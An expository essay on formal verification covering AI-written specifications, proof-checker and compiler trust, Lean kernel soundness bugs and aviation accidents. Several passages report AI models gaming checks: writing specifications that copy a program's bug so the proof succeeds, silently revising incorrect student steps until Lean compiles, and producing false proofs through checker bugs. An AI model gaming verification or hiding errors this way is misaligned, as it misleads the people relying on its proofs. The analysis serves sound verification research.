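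Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. *FaithformBench* (2026) deliberately changed the 45 to 51 and asked AI models to translate the false step into Lean. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that one model, Kimina, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. In the same way, a program whose precondition no input can meet satisfies every postcondition.

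Other specifications leave out effects that their form cannot express. Preconditions and postconditions relate a program's inputs to its results, so they don't cover how long the program takes to run. A cryptographic routine can always return the right answer and still reveal its key to anyone who measures the delays. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a large collection of security software, but had to check for timing leaks with separate measuring tools.

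Finally, a specification can match a paper or textbook instead of the system it is supposed to describe. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* recounts how the Specula team asked Claude to specify Etcd, a distributed database that uses a protocol called Raft. Claude's specification passed all the team's initial checks, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd's code. In another case, a model wrote that servers in a system called ZooKeeper keep every vote they receive, as textbook protocols often do, but in the actual code a server's new vote replaces its old one.

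A formalized theorem can also differ from the main result its paper announces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of these does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

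### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

If agents write the specification as well as the proof, how often they make these mistakes matters a great deal. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models programming-contest problems and 903 faulty C programs, without revealing that the programs were faulty. A good specification should make verification of these programs fail. For each model, the researchers could classify the specification as correct for only about a quarter of the programs. Across the three models, 185 faulty programs passed verification. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak, and in the other 111 it had copied the program's mistake. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models could probably have done better.

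Wang and colleagues also found that copying the program into the specification can make the proof easier. One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells. It starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that touches its sides. A correct program computes the size as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given both the problem and the program, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the program matched it. When it was given only the program, it used the program's formula as the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. Because that proof compares the code with a copy of itself, it would also have succeeded if the formula had been wrong.

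With real software, people must also decide how much to specify. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 bug reports from existing Python projects. Only 56% passed an audit by a panel of AI models. The specifications mostly described each function correctly but covered too few of the functions that a fix had to change. An agent that wrote its own specification fixed no more bugs than one that wrote none. When given a correct specification, the agent fixed about 95% of the bugs instead of 85%.

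Newer models do much better at translating mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) collected 227 theorem statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. A judge also rejected 54 translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Textbook theorems are also shorter and more precise than bug reports.

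Models tend to correct mistakes without reporting them, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants to know whether the original request made sense. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. In many of those cases Lean would not compile the student's mistake, so the tool kept revising its translation until it compiled. A tool that did this to a customer's contradictory requirements would hide a problem that only the customer can resolve.

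### Reading, running and attacking a specification

The most direct remedy is for people to read the specification. According to Amster and colleagues, the makers of a 2025 benchmark for verified programs read their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poor translations of the task. But some statements are too long to read with care. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An AI company called Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, using definitions that take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made such an intricate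 theorem false, but a successful proof would not reveal a specification that is too weak.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, pairs gave the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. An agent may also change a specification after people have approved it. In a later project, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), software blocks the agents that write the code from editing an approved specification. Any counterexample a reviewing agent finds becomes a permanent test. Philipp concedes that "a wrong specification can be frozen" too.

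Another remedy is to run the specification. Agarwal and colleagues compile each one into a program that returns yes or no for a given input and output, and test it on cases where the right verdict is known. Many of the cases it should reject come from a programming-contest site where competitors devise inputs to break each other's solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the 581 tasks when the tests included only valid inputs and correct answers, but only 58% when they also included invalid and wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 78%. This method works only if someone knows the right answers in advance, and like all testing, it can miss an error that appears only in a case nobody tried.

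Ordinary tests can also catch some errors in a specification. When a test calls a verified program, Dafny can use only the program's postcondition to prove that the test will succeed. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 once wrote a postcondition that allowed any result below −1 as well as the intended ones. Dafny verified the program but could not prove that any of the tests would succeed.

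Researchers can also test a specification with programs it should reject, as DeepMind did when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Ma and colleagues required each specification in their benchmark to reject the program from before the bug fix. They then altered the correct program one operator at a time, for instance by changing < to ≤, and checked that verification failed. If an altered program still passes, either the change made no difference or the specification has a hole. Because small changes reveal only small holes, the team also had AI models try to write wrong programs that would pass. For example, a program that returns an empty list is wrong but passes the first sorting specification.

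A proof can replace this search if it shows that the specification allows only one output for each input. The two-clause specification for sorting whole numbers allows only one because the first item must be the smallest, the second must be the smallest of the rest, and so on. Any program that meets it therefore sorts correctly. But many good specifications should allow several outputs. A route planner, for example, may return any of several equally short routes. A specification can also allow only one output and still be wrong, like the contract that requires removing the last item of an array instead of the first.

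The remaining option is an AI auditor. Amster and colleagues suspected that a model that had just read "sort a list" would read the specification as describing sorting and miss what it leaves out. In *claimcheck*, one model therefore translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and a second compares the translation with the request. For the array contract, the first model wrote that the result contains all elements except the last one, and the second flagged that this dropped an element from the wrong end. Each method's score was the average of the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of bad ones it caught. Depending on the formal language, the two-step method scored 88% to 93%, while a single model that saw the request and the specification together, with the same hints, scored 83% to 89%. With the strongest judge they tried, the advantage almost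 disappeared.

Auditors still approve many wrong specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written itself, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. An auditor also has only the request to compare the specification with, so anything the customer forgot to ask for will be missing from both.

### Systems that nobody can specify

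All these checks assume that somebody knows what the system should do. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal methods work for clients, argues that for most systems nobody does. The field's successes are nearly all systems like compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, which, unlike web browsers and word processors, have clear boundaries and a purpose that everyone agrees on. Clients asked for a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. When told that the system doesn't conform to it, they may answer that this doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

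The essay's main example is PDF, which is hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. People who can't open a file tend to blame the program that reads it, so every PDF reader tries to repair malformed files, and each does so a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, most files are neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal definition, working with the association that maintains the standard, but the result matches neither what existing readers do nor any agreed idea of what they should do. Easier proofs would not have helped, because people had not agreed on what they wanted PDF readers to do, and the essay says even Claude can't tell them that.

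The essay grants that a system without a full specification can still have a useful partial one. The Rust compiler checks that programs written in the safe part of the language make no memory errors, whatever the programs are for. Engineers could likewise prove, without first defining what a PDF is, that a PDF reader never reads past the end of a buffer.

Philipp's security software shows what this kind of specification can achieve and what it can miss. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions, but for most of the modules these established only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. This rules out many of the flaws that attackers exploit, but two serious bugs remained. A routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest of the scheme's key sizes.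 Official test data for the larger sizes revealed the error. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had combined the inputs to a key in the wrong order. All the proofs succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with another SSH program, which doesn't use the key, but the first encrypted message was unreadable.

Reading past the end of an array is a mistake in any program, so one specification can serve for all of them. But the right order for the ingredients of an SSH key comes from one published standard, so somebody has to read that standard and write the order into a specification.

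## Assumptions about the machine and the proof checker

Even with the right specification, a proved program can go wrong when it runs. Its proof depends on assumptions about the meaning of the programming language and about the compiler, operating system, processor and proof checker. These unproved assumptions make up much of the proof's trusted base. Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of them, and by 2026 they had done so for compilers, the timing of a small processor and proof checkers.

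### The layers under one program

Suppose the bank writes its withdrawal program in Lean, proves it correct there, compiles it and installs it in a cash machine. The guarantee then depends on five layers:

| Layer | What the bank assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language semantics | Each instruction does what the formal model of the language describes | The model has unlimited integers, but the real balance wraps round |
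| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code | A faulty optimization removes the check that amount ≤ balance |
| Operating system | No other program can change this one's memory | Another program overwrites the balance |
| Processor | Each machine instruction does what the manual describes | A faulty memory chip flips one bit of the balance |
| Proof assistant | Its logic is consistent and it accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" of a false theorem |

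A theorem about the source code alone depends on much less. According to *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, it needs only Lean's logic, the proof assistant's kernel (the small program that decides whether a proof is valid), and a working computer to run the check. Users don't have to trust the tools that search for proofs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Running the compiled program also requires trust in the other layers. For Lean, these include two compilers, one that translates the program into C and another that turns the C into machine code.

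seL4 has no operating system beneath it, but seL4's developers have to assume things that most programmers never think about. They trust about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They also assume that no device misuses its direct access to memory, since a faulty network card could overwrite the kernel without the processor being involved. In one place the proof assistant could not force them to be thorough. They had to work out by hand which conditions keep the kernel's own use of memory well behaved, and then proved that the kernel meets those conditions. If they missed one, the proof would still go through. They consider all these assumptions much likelier to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof assistant.

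A processor model that is accurate enough to prove one theorem can be wrong for another. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, examined a formal model of ARM processors about 7,000 lines long. ARM's manual leaves the results of some instructions "UNKNOWN", which means they may vary from one moment to the next. The model represents every such result by a single fixed, unspecified value, so it would almost certainly let someone prove that an instruction always gives the same unknown result, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this matters for the theorems researchers had proved with the model, which concerned keeping processes apart.

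### The midpoint of a large array

The best-known failure of a language model in this sense is in binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted array. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the one it wants, and repeats. If "low" and "high" are the first and last positions still in play, the usual way to find the middle is:

```
mid := (low + high) / 2
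```

In *Programming Pearls* (1986), a widely read book, Jon Bentley proved a program containing this line correct and then tested it. Twenty years later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program had a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

The formula is right for mathematical integers, but Java stores these positions in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In an array of 1.5 billion items, positions run from 0 to 1,499,999,999 and the first midpoint is 749,999,999. If the wanted item is in the upper half, low becomes 750,000,000, and low + high should be 2,249,999,999. That is too large, so the sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297 and the next midpoint is −1,022,483,648. The array has no such position, so the program stops with an error. In C,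 the program might read unrelated memory instead.

Testing was unlikely to reveal this in the 1980s, when nobody had arrays of more than a billion items. A proof in a model with 32-bit integers would have revealed it, because the engineer would have had to show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647. That can't be done without a limit on the length of the array. The engineer could add such a limit as a precondition, or change the line to:

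```
mid := low + (high − low) / 2
```

Here no intermediate result is larger than high. In the example, the second midpoint comes out as 1,124,999,999, as it should.

The repair also depends on the language, and Bloch gave a different formula for C and C++, which he corrected two years later. The original formula added two signed integers and relied on how the machine handles overflow, but the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may do anything with it. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. A test can reveal that the proof's model of the machine is wrong, but only if it uses an input on which the model and the machine differ.

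### Proofs that cover the compiler's output

An engineer who has the language right still depends on a compiler to translate the program correctly. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

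One of them was CompCert, whose developers had used Rocq to prove that the machine code it produces behaves like the C source. The researchers found wrong-code errors in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no such errors. Random testing can't show that none were left. But the tests kept finding errors in the optimizing stages of ordinary compilers and found none in the corresponding stages of CompCert, which is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

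Engineers can also leave the compiler unverified and prove something about its output. The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code, but seL4's developers later added a proof that the compiled kernel matches it. Automatic tools produce this proof for the processors they support, if the user compiles with the right settings. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about xv6, the OSS-Verify theorems and DeepMind's Signal theorem are also about machine code. If the compiler makes a mistake that matters to such a theorem, the proof fails. Unlike CompCert's proof, which covers every program CompCert compiles, each of these proofs covers one compiled file, and someone may have to repair it after every change to the program or the compiler.

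Removing the compiler from the trusted base also makes the proof depend more on the formal description of the processor, which can contain errors, like the one found in the official RISC-V description during the xv6 work. For seL4, the step from C to machine code also relies on two automated solvers that seL4's developers consider less trustworthy than Isabelle.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the missing clock

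In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from the way processors save time. A processor often guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. Murray and van Oorschot use this piece of C to explain what that does to a proof:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }
```

The program reads item i of the array only if i is a valid position. If i is too large, the processor may still predict that the test will succeed and fetch data from beyond the end of the array. When the prediction proves wrong, the processor discards the value without storing it in r. But code that uses the value before then can change the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, in a way that depends on the value. An attacker can detect this change by timing later reads.

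A proof that r only ever receives items of the array remains valid, because the final contents of r and of main memory are what the model predicts. But the belief that a program cannot reveal a secret it never reads turned out to be false. Most formal models of processors did not include a clock, so their theorems about secrecy could not cover leaks through timing. seL4's developers had stated that their confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data and excludes timing.

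Cryptographers had long known about timing leaks and wrote "constant-time" programs, whose running time doesn't depend on any secret. These programs also rely on assumptions about hardware. HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-type processors.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) uses a leakage contract to include timing in the model. A processor manual describes how each instruction changes registers and memory but not how long it takes. A leakage contract adds a list of what timing may depend on. Under the usual contract for cryptography, these are the program's branches, the memory addresses it uses, and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. Programmers must keep secrets out of these, and the processor's timing must not depend on anything else.

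For any fixed program and public data, and leaving aside outside inputs and interrupts, the property of the processor is:

```
if    L(n, s) = L(n, s′)  for all secrets s, s′ and every n
then  T(m, s) = T(m, s′)  for all secrets s, s′ and every m
```

L(n, s) is the list of events that the contract allows to leak during the first n instructions when the secret is s. T(m, s) is everything an observer could learn from the processor's timing during the first m clock cycles. If changing the secret never changes the permitted leaks, it must never change the timing either. The theorem therefore rules out timing attacks without listing specific ones such as Spectre, so it also covers attacks that nobody has discovered, provided an attacker can see only what T includes.

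Interrupts make this harder to state. A processor may usually respond to an interrupt at any of several moments. If it chose the moment according to a secret bit, its choice would reveal the bit, even though either choice would be legal. This is the problem with refinement and secrecy from the first section. Lau and colleagues solve it by requiring that public information alone determine such choices.

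They proved their theorem in Rocq for the circuit design of a small processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts. They also verified a tool that recognises programs which keep to the contract, and applied it to an implementation of the cipher Salsa20. The combined theorem is that this program, run on this processor, does not leak its secrets through timing. The contract is not part of that statement, so a mistake in the contract could not make it misleading. But the processor is far simpler than commercial ones, running only one thread and a small selection of RISC-V instructions, and the model leaves out power consumption, which attackers can also measure.

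An operating system can reduce timing leaks between programs, but only with help from the hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on proving that the seL4 kernel does this. The kernel must either give each program its own part of a cache or, when it switches programs, clear the traces left by the first and then wait until a fixed time. Earlier tests found that x86 and ARM processors lacked instructions to clear some of these traces, so no kernel could close every channel on them. An experimental RISC-V platform now has the missing features, and the proof is still under way.

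### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Users of proof assistants had few reasons to worry about the last layer until 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in all kinds of software. People working with AI found seven bugs in Rocq. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was not very alarming, because exploiting it required a malicious program to run inside the same process as the proof assistant's kernel, and such a program already had easier ways to cheat.

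Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file did not use "sorry" to skip a step, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, not on number theory. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof assistant's kernel had omitted a check when processing a certain kind of data type definition. Lean's developers, led by de Moura, fixed the bug within an hour of the report and released the fix the same day. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

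Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to examine Lean's kernel and found several other mistakes. The version that Lean released on 10 August lists a dozen changes to the kernel, some of them only precautions. On 21 August, Lean fixed three more bugs that could lead to a proof of a contradiction, all reported by Selsam. One was in Lean's memory management and mattered only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. That update also required a newer version of an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept wrong results.

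An honest user was unlikely to trigger any of these bugs by accident. De Moura reports that ordinary Lean code could not trigger the Collatz bug, because another part of Lean checks the code's arguments first, and the three August bugs also needed deliberately constructed input. The danger is greater when an AI agent is rewarded for writing proofs that Lean accepts. Lean's manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

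### When two checkers fail together

Lean can export a proof as plain data, which lets other programs check it. This is a good defence against ordinary programming errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million.

The Collatz proof passed both the official checker and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that the official one had omitted, but the version Kumar used had a different bug that let the proof through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Someone looking for a proof that passes two checkers can combine their weaknesses, so the one-in-a-million figure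 no longer applies. Lean advised users to update both programs.

In August the two checkers failed together again, on a false proof built around one of the bugs Selsam reported. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that bug, but it did have the Collatz bug because its author had copied the design of that part from the official checker. Independent checkers still stopped most of the false proofs. For example, nanoda caught all the mistakes in Selsam's earlier batch. But how much a second checker adds depends on how differently it was written from the first and whether users keep it up to date.

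Lean's developers then began to verify the checkers themselves. Breitner first tried to build one that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow. Under his close supervision, Claude then wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

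This removes programming mistakes in con-leche from the trusted base, but not the compiler or the software that con-leche runs on. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. The approach is partly circular, since the official checker verified con-leche's proof. This would matter only if a bug in the official checker had let through a mistake in that proof, which is possible but much less likely than a bug in unverified code.

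Most mathematicians already make the assumption about set theory, or one close to it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated a version of the logic behind Lean into standard set theory with added axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that theory would be a serious problem for mathematics, beyond its effect on proofs about bank balances.

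### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of program proofs in 1979. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result, a process that tends to expose mistakes. Mathematicians don't rely on derivations in formal logic, which almost never exist. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would give proofs about programs the same scrutiny, because they are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They said that believing the message would be an act of faith, and that no verifier would ever produce it for real software.

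Their prediction has failed for at least some real software, since there are 1.6 million lines of proof about xv6. Their argument about readers is harder to dismiss. One reply is that mathematicians read each other's proofs partly to catch mistakes in long chains of reasoning, which a computer checks far more reliably. Xena reports that three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have been retracted because of a sign error, and all three came without Lean code.

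People can also scrutinize the statement and the checkers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that in a day, but according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within about a day and obtained the same exported proof. They ran it through several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, and used two separate tools to confirm that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. This is the kind of social process De Millo and colleagues wanted, applied to a short statement and a handful of programs instead of the proof.

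In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, a person knows that a theorem is true only after studying the argument and being convinced by it. That is a reasonable standard for understanding mathematics, but a bank's customers mainly need the theorem about their accounts to be true. A misstated theorem is more likely to go unnoticed in the specification of one bank's software, which may have two or three readers, than in a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which has thousands.

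De Millo and colleagues also feared that designers would remove safeguards from programs they believed to be perfect. The designers of one 1970s programming language made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program written in it to be verified. An engineer can keep the safeguards, for example by having the cash machine check for a negative balance even though a theorem rules one out. The check takes almost no computation and still works when an assumption fails.

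### Proofs about models and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in 1988. Mathematical proofs apply to abstract objects such as algorithms and models, but a running program is a physical process, and people can only find out whether it matches the model by observing it. A proof therefore cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do.

A proof about software applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, and the people who verify systems mostly accept this. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which repeatedly access some memory cells to change the contents of their neighbours. Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A successful attack doesn't refute a theorem proved in such a model, but the theorem doesn't protect the victim. seL4's developers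 likewise say that their proof doesn't apply if a cosmic ray alters the memory.

A proof can narrow the search for problems without being an absolute guarantee, so Fetzer's objection is not decisive. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, who wrote that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that attackers and reviewers have to look at what remains. Tests depend on assumptions about the physical world too, since a program that passes on one machine may fail on another with a faulty chip.

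The objection applies more strongly to the way people talk about proofs. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second search result for "seL4 proofs" was a page by its developers explaining why the proofs don't establish this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Customers who hear that a product is "proved secure" can't be expected to do the same. Murray and van Oorschot compare the list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

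Engineers can at least test the assumptions by observation, as Fetzer's argument implies they must. The ARM model with the "UNKNOWN" results is based on one by Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen, who compared their model's predictions extensively with the behaviour of real ARM processors. Such tests can show that the model gives the wrong result for an instruction, but they could not have revealed Spectre, because the model does not include timing.

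## Accidents in which the software met its specification

A verified program that runs exactly as its proof assumes achieves the requirement only if the domain assumptions are also true, and in some well-known accidents they were false.

### From the specification to the requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for requirements, set out how assumptions, specification and requirement fit together in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". As Zave sums it up, the paper shows that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". The core of the scheme fits on one line:

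```
W, S ⊢ R
```

The formula W, S ⊢ R means that the requirement R follows logically from the domain assumptions W and the specification S. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, restricts S to what the machine shares with its surroundings, such as a switch it can turn or a sensor it can read. R usually concerns things further from the machine.

Jackson's example is a lift. Suppose the requirement R is that a rising car stops within half an inch of the floor. The specification S requires the machine to switch the motor on, wait for that floor's sensor, and switch the motor off. In Jackson's version of W, the assumptions about the world, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies R. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches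 instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and people may trip. The program still satisfies S, because S does not specify where the car stops.

So the passengers need both a proof that the program satisfies S and an argument that R follows from W and S. That argument can fail because S has one of the faults of wording described earlier, but it can also fail when S is worded exactly as intended and W is false.

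### The Airbus at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, part of a software engineering textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software had met its specification.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has two other means of slowing down. Panels on the wings, called ground spoilers, destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers are extremely dangerous in the air. Two years earlier one had deployed on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore had to work out whether the aircraft was on the ground. If the pilots had selected the spoilers, it extended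 them on this condition:

```
   (left strut compressed  and  right strut compressed)
or (left wheel > 72 knots  and  right wheel > 72 knots)
```

The struts are the shock absorbers of the main landing gear, and each needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress. The thrust reversers depended only on the first line. The pilots could not override either test.

The requirement (R) was that the spoilers and reversers must work on the runway and stay shut in the air. The condition above was part of the specification (S). The description of the world (W) included the assumption that an aircraft which has landed will promptly compress both struts or spin both wheels.

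The crew had heard warnings of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so they flew faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right against a crosswind, but the wind had shifted behind them and was well above the 10-knot limit for a tailwind. The right wheel touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left strut did not register the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the first line of the condition was false. The second was false too, because the left wheel was off the ground and the right one was skimming over the water without spinning up. The wheel brakes had their own speed test and started about four seconds after the spoilers and reversers. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres an hour).

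The bank was only part of the problem. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still supporting 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both struts. Even with the wings level, the aircraft would have had to roll for about four seconds before the software recognised that it had landed.

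Leyman, who had once been in charge of A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different:

| Change | Stopping point (metres from the start of the runway) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| Tailwind of 10 knots | 2,955 |
| Braking triggered by one main wheel and the nose wheel | 2,745 |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 |

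A slower approach would have kept the aircraft on the runway, and so would a different braking logic, though only just. The official inquiry named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. Leyman thought it pointless to single out one cause, which seems right, since any of several changes would have prevented the accident.

If Airbus had made the test easier to pass, the spoilers or reversers would have been more likely to open in flight. A proof could show which landings a given test covers, but someone would still have to decide how much risk of one accident to accept in order to avoid the other.

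### Sensors and pilots on the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. Both crashes involved a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains what Boeing designed MCAS to do.

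The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

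On the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that MCAS departed from its design on either flight when it responded to these false high readings.

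In its safety assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it at once, and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the engineering requirements had to be.

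Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. A false angle of attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and makes the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The accident crews therefore faced several problems at once, with no indication of which to deal with first, while the pilots in the simulator had only one to diagnose.

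The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault and landed safely after switching the electric trim off, back on, and then off again. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched it off, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. They appear from the recorded data to have later switched the trim back on, after which MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

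Here W was written down, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted it. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its aircraft models. A formal proof of R that took those assumptions as premises could have been valid and would have given the designers another reason for confidence.

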